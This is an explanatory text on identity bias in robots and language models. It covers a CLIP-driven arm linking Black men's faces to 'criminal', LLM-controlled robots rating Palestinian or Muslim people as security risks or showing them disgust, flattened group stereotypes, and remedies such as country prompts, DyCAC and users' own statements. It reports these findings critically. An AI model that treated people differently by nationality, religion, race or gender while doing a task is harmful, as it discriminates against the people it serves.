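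A passport-style photograph doesn't show whether somebody is a doctor or a criminal, so a robot that packs a block in response to either word is going by appearance. The robot chose Black men's faces about 10 per cent more often when told to pack a "criminal" instead of a "person", and Latino men's faces about 10 per cent more often when told to pack a "janitor". It was less likely to choose women of any group for "doctor", and more likely to choose Black and Latina women for "homemaker". Over all the commands, it packed about 50 per cent of the blocks with men's faces and 40 per cent of those with women's.

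Hundt and colleagues counted any statistically significant difference between groups as a harmful stereotype, and found such differences in 27 of the 28 pairs they compared. This count overstates the problem, because with so many trials even a gap of less than one percentage point can be significant, and some of the gaps were that small. But the largest gap, at 11.7 points, is too big to dismiss.

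On average, the robot packed nothing in 33 per cent of trials. The researchers count these trials as successful refusals, but note that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100 per cent. The robot had no means of recognising an improper command, so its score is not evidence of good judgement.

Roboticists had added CLIP so that the arm could handle unfamiliar objects, and CLIP's associations came with it. Nobody had programmed the arm to label Black men as criminals, whereas Rich had written the entry for WOMAN into Grundy herself. Later vision-language models have similar faults. In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such models with more than 30 million images and found that they inferred people's character and abilities from visible signs of identity.

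### Giving the robot a nationality or religion

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, examined a situation closer to that of a care robot with a user's details on file. Masoumeh Mansouri, who had criticised how robots store cultural knowledge, was a co-author. Lindahl (2025), announcing the paper's journal publication for Carnegie Mellon University, called it the first evaluation of how robots that use language models behave when they have access to a user's personal information.

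The researchers worked without a physical robot and followed SayCan, a method in which a robot has a fixed list of possible actions and a language model calculates how probable each one is as a continuation of a prompt. The robot then takes the most probable action. One prompt listed three distances at which a robot can stand from a person (close, moderate or far) and ended with a sentence about how far it would stand from "a German person". The researchers replaced "German" with other nationalities, religions, ethnic groups, genders, ages and disabilities, and did the same for other common robot tasks. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a robot's own computer.

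| Decision | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's facial expression | Sadness for a Palestinian person | Disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people; fear for an Arab person |
| Preferred distance is "far" | Only for an autistic person | For atheist and Jewish people |
| Security risk is "high" | Probability about 0.5 for an Iraqi person, near zero for most others | Probability at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people |
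| Office is "dirty" | Probability at least 0.8 for a "Gypsy" person | Probability above 0.5 only for a Black person |

In other tasks, the model had to choose between two people. The researchers ran each prompt with the people in both orders, because a model may favour whoever comes first. When the task was to help a guest in a hotel lobby, GPT-3.5 was more likely to choose American, Australian and British guests, with an average difference in probability of 0.36. If the two probabilities add up to one, that is 68 per cent against 32. It was also more likely to choose people of these nationalities to carry a heavy box, with a difference of 0.32.

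These probabilities look like the likeliness values in CARESSES, but they mean something different. A likeliness of 0.7 is an estimate, accurate or not, that seven in ten members of a group have a habit. Mistral's 0.7 is the probability that the word "high" comes next in a particular sentence. A designer who read it as an estimate that seven in ten Palestinians are dangerous would be mistaking a pattern in text for a fact about people.

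In the distance task, a language model has to choose among "close", "moderate" and "far", so it always gives an answer, whereas experts writing a table by hand can leave out an entry when they lack evidence. Azeem and colleagues based the task on the CARESSES demonstration by Khaliq and colleagues, in which the robot kept the same distance from everybody because its guidelines gave no reason to vary it.

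The prompts told the models nothing about the person except their identity, and did not allow them to answer that it depends. That makes the test artificial, but a robot that relies on a cultural default has no other information either. A more serious weakness is that the researchers used one wording for most tasks. They ran each prompt only once because identical prompts always give the same result, but a small change in wording could produce a different one. GPT-3.5 expected a "Gypsy" person's office to be dirty but not a Romani person's, although both words refer to the same people. A robot's behaviour towards a resident could therefore depend on which word the care home's clerk had typed.

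The researchers also measured how evenly each model spread its harmful answers among groups. A score of 100 per cent means that every group was equally likely to receive one. GPT-3.5 scored 20 per cent or less for security risk by nationality, while Mistral scored at least 61 per cent on everything. The score does not measure how often a model gives harmful answers. A model that rated everybody as risky would get a perfect score, and one that rated a single nationality as risky 1 per cent of the time and the others never would get the worst possible score. GPT-3.5 gave most groups almost no harmful answers, so its low scores reflect a few groups that it treated much worse. A designer needs to know both the total amount of harm and how unevenly it falls.

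### What has been found with newer models

GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are now old, and newer models might not behave this way. Martim Brandão, another member of the team, returned to the question with different colleagues in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an AI model to describe 3,157 real traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, then checked the descriptions by hand and removed any mention of who the pedestrian was. They made copies that differed only in one added detail, such as the pedestrian's religion, and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

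The results varied greatly between models. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92 per cent of pedestrians when the description gave no gender, but for only 61 per cent of women. GPT-4o, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2024, nearly always stopped, though slightly less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones. That difference was statistically significant but only half a percentage point, or about 16 of 3,157 scenes. GPT-4o refused when the researchers asked it to guess a pedestrian's gender or ethnicity from photographs.

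Qwen-3's result suggests that the program writing a care robot's prompts should leave out a person's gender when it is irrelevant to the decision, because including it can make the model treat her worse. The same applies to route planning. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) reports unfair results when a model chose a robot's path through a building from prompts that described people in terms such as "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and "Mary, 55 years old, American". A robot needs none of these details to plan a path, and if Tom and Mary get different routes, nobody can tell whether the cause was name, age, gender or origin.

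*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) covers more recent models but uses written moral dilemmas instead of robot tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 decided in favour of Hispanic people in 9.7 per cent of cases and against them in 25.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed smaller differences. All three decided in favour of Muslims more often than against them, by 3.5 to 7.3 percentage points, whereas Mistral 7B had rated Muslims a security risk. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but they show that a designer can't assume a newer model has the same biases as an older one, or that it has no biases.

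Azeem and colleagues found that a label can change what a model decides about a person, and this general finding has therefore held up in models from 2024 to early 2026. None of the later studies repeated the original tasks, so the specific results have not been confirmed in these models. A robot with a current model may well not frown at Iraqis, but its makers would have to test it to find out.

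### Why the members of a group come out alike

A language model with no hostility towards any group could still describe a group's members as more alike than they are. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) investigated this in *Large language models that replace human participants* because some researchers and companies had begun to use language models in place of people in surveys. They give two reasons to expect models to do this.

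First, the text a model learns from rarely states who wrote it. When the words "a Hindu" appear on a web page, the author may well be an outsider, or an insider explaining what Hindus are supposed to do. If Mr Sen posts his recipe for fish curry, he has no reason to add that he is a Hindu. The model therefore learns to connect the word "Hindu" more with what people say about Hindus than with what Hindus say about everyday subjects such as food.

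The second reason is that training rewards a model for giving high probability to likely text, which, they argue, discourages variety. This needs a qualification. The usual training penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 60 per cent of a group's members write that they like singing and 40 per cent that they don't. A model that predicts these two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average penalty of

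0.6 × −ln(0.6) + 0.4 × −ln(0.4) = 0.67

A model that exaggerates the majority, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, has an average penalty of

0.6 × −ln(0.95) + 0.4 × −ln(0.05) = 1.23

A model that represents the minority correctly gets a lower penalty, so this kind of training doesn't by itself remove variety. Some of the variety is probably lost later, when companies train the model further to give answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer the typical answer, the model learns to give it every time. A robot that always chooses the most probable answer then removes any remaining variety, as the CARESSES robot did when it waved to every British user.

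Wang and colleagues tested their predictions on 3,200 people in the United States and four language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. People answered open questions, for example about immigration or what life is like for somebody like them, and some answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers told the models to answer the same questions from the perspective of each identity, 100 times per identity.

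For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members of the group had written. When the models were asked what life is like for a person with impaired vision, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). When asked for a visually impaired person's opinion on immigration, GPT-4 wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A care robot that relied on this model might likewise relate every subject to a blind resident's blindness.

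The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. The researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, and the two GPT models' answers tended to fall into only three of them across 100 attempts. On life as a non-binary person, the models' answers often described other people ignoring one's pronouns, as if this were the same difficulty for everyone. One non-binary participant explained that they use both "he" and "they".

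These measurements date from the summer of 2023 and may not describe the models available now. The researchers expect the problem to persist in newer models as long as companies train them in much the same way. The study did not include nationalities or religions. Its explanation should apply to them, since outsiders write a great deal about Hindus and Italians too, but the size of the effect could differ.

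### Telling the model which country the user comes from

Designers often try to adapt a language model to a user's culture by naming a country in the prompt. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works, and they later extended the study to models released up to May 2024. They used ten questions from large international surveys of values, such as whether more respect for authority would be a good thing. Social scientists use the answers to place each country on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression.

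The researchers asked five GPT models the same questions and placed the models' answers on the map. When the prompt didn't name a country, all five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. A robot that uses such a model and has no information about its user therefore does not start from a neutral position.

When the prompt named a country, the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and that country's survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, it fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But naming the country reduced the distance for only 71 per cent of countries, and increased it for some others. For Finland, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The model may have exaggerated whatever makes Finns distinctive, though the distances alone can't confirm that.

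Tao and colleagues compared only averages, and their prompt asked the model to answer as "an average human being" (or a similar phrase) who was born in a country and lives there. This is reasonable for a study of countries, but a robot deals with individual users. The prompt leaves out people like Mrs Christou, who was born in Cyprus and has spent most of her life in Britain, and the study did not test whether the answers would suit any particular Finn or Jordanian.

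A small invented example shows how much an average can hide. Ten Indian residents of a care home rate how hot they like their food, from 1 for very mild to 5 for very hot. Five of them answer 1 and five answer 5, so the average is 3. Here are three ways in which a robot could choose their lunches:

| Method | Average heat served | Residents who get exactly what they want | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
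| The model answers 3 for every Indian | 3 | None | 2 points |
| The model answers 1 or 5 at random, equally often | 3, in the long run | Half, on average | 2 points |
| The robot uses each resident's own answer | 3 | All | 0 points |

All three methods match the group's average, so they would get a perfect score on a test like the one with the map. The first gives all the residents a medium curry, which none of them asked for. The second reproduces the variety in the group but gives half the residents the opposite of what they want, so its average error is no smaller than the first method's.

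### More varied answers and better training

The second method in the table, a proposed remedy for flattening, has the model produce a range of answers instead of only the most likely one. The usual way is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes less probable words more likely to appear. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and found the answers too uniform at the ordinary setting of 1.0. By 1.4 the model was writing nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

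Even if sampling worked perfectly, it would be more useful to the kitchen than to a robot serving one resident. A cook who asks what Indian residents might want should hear that some like mild food and some like it hot, so that both are available. Sampling would also help a designer test a robot on many different imaginary users.

Another approach is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on cultural material. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) turns to fine-tuning after noting that naming a country in the prompt does not fully remove the Western default. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) uses training conversations that language models generated from prompts that included Hofstede's dimensions. A model trained on such conversations may come closer to a country's average while learning that everyone in the country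 talks as the dimensions suggest. An expert would find this harder to detect than a stereotype in CARESSES, where the scores could be read and challenged.

### Treating a person as a changing mixture of countries

In *Don't Box Me In*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) object to systems that assign each user one fixed culture. Their program, DyCAC, works with an existing language model and updates its picture of the user after every remark.

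1. It has Hofstede's six scores for many countries. From the user's first remark, the language model selects the few countries whose ways of communicating seem to fit best.
2. After each new remark, it gives every selected country a weight, which depends on how well the remark fits that country and on what the program had already concluded about the user. It drops countries with low weights and tries others.
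3. It averages the countries' scores according to their weights.
4. It also estimates the six scores directly from the way the user is talking, without reference to any country.
5. It combines the two results:

final profile = (1 − λ) × mixture of countries + λ × direct estimate

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the user's own style counts. Suppose a user's remarks give a weight of 0.75 to a country with an individualism score of 80, and 0.25 to one with a score of 40. The mixture has a score of 70. If her own style suggests a score of 30, and λ is 0.5, the final score is 50.

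This works better than the CARESSES network for somebody who is partly Italian and partly German, because the program doesn't have to settle on one nationality. But it uses national averages to describe one person, which Hofstede himself calls a common error. It can also attribute traits to her that she has shown no sign of. In the researchers' example, a remark about personal autonomy and direct decisions moves the profile towards the United States. All six American scores then gain influence, including those for uncertainty avoidance and indulgence, although she has mentioned neither. The CARESSES robot made a similar assumption when it asked Kabir about Japanese breakfasts after he had mentioned a kimono.

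The formula also keeps λ constant throughout the conversation. With λ at 0.5, the countries still make up half the profile after a hundred remarks, by which point a default should have lost most of its influence.

DyCAC's memory is more promising for care robots. It stores facts and preferences that the user has stated, separately from the program's guesses about what the user believes and wants. After each remark it can add, revise or withdraw an item if the language model is confident enough in the change. A program like this could record that Mrs Chakrabarti likes fish curry, then withdraw the entry if she said after her husband's death that she had given up fish.

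The researchers tested DyCAC on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the overall score from 3.56 to 3.80, and the score for achieving the character's goal from 7.39 to 7.93 out of 10. The best competing method scored 3.75 overall. On a test of how well models recognise emotions in seven languages, DyCAC raised a different model's score on written examples from 31.4 to 41.9, while a rival method reached 41.4.

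DyCAC therefore did clearly better than a model without such a method and slightly better than competing methods. These scores do not separate the effect of the cultural profile from that of the memory. In the role-plays, a language model also played the other character and another gave the scores, so no human user could say that the program had misjudged them.

### Using what the person has said

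A simpler remedy is to put the person's own statements in the prompt and leave out their group. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they looked for ways to widen the range of a model's answers. Short descriptions of imaginary individuals, with details such as a cat called George and a favourite meal of chicken and rice, produced the widest range on three of the four models. All four could reach their widest range without prompts that mentioned race, gender, age or disability. Similarly, "likes mild food and dislikes being hurried" is more useful in a robot's prompt than "Indian woman, 78".

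Language models make such statements easier to collect. The CARESSES robot learned about Kabir only from his answers to direct questions. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use language models, describes LILAC, a system that lets people correct a robot in ordinary words while it carries out a task. With a robot like that, Mrs Christou could say "not so close" as it approached, instead of waiting for it to ask about hugs.

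Putting a statement in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it, as experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues showed. For anything important, the robot should also store the statement outside the model, in a list that the resident and staff can read, and an ordinary program should check the model's decisions against that list. The language model would still handle the conversation, but if the list records that Mrs Rao eats no meat, the program can block a beef stew whatever the model suggests.

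To check whether a resident's own words have replaced the default, designers can adapt the method that Yoldas and colleagues used for pedestrians. They would write a few hundred requests, such as "I'd like something mild today", and give each one to the robot several times, changing only the nationality or religion in the resident's file. If the same request gets a resident listed as "Indian" a spicier lunch than one listed as "British", the label is still affecting the decision. They would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced the model, because the new one may have different defaults and nobody can inspect them in advance.
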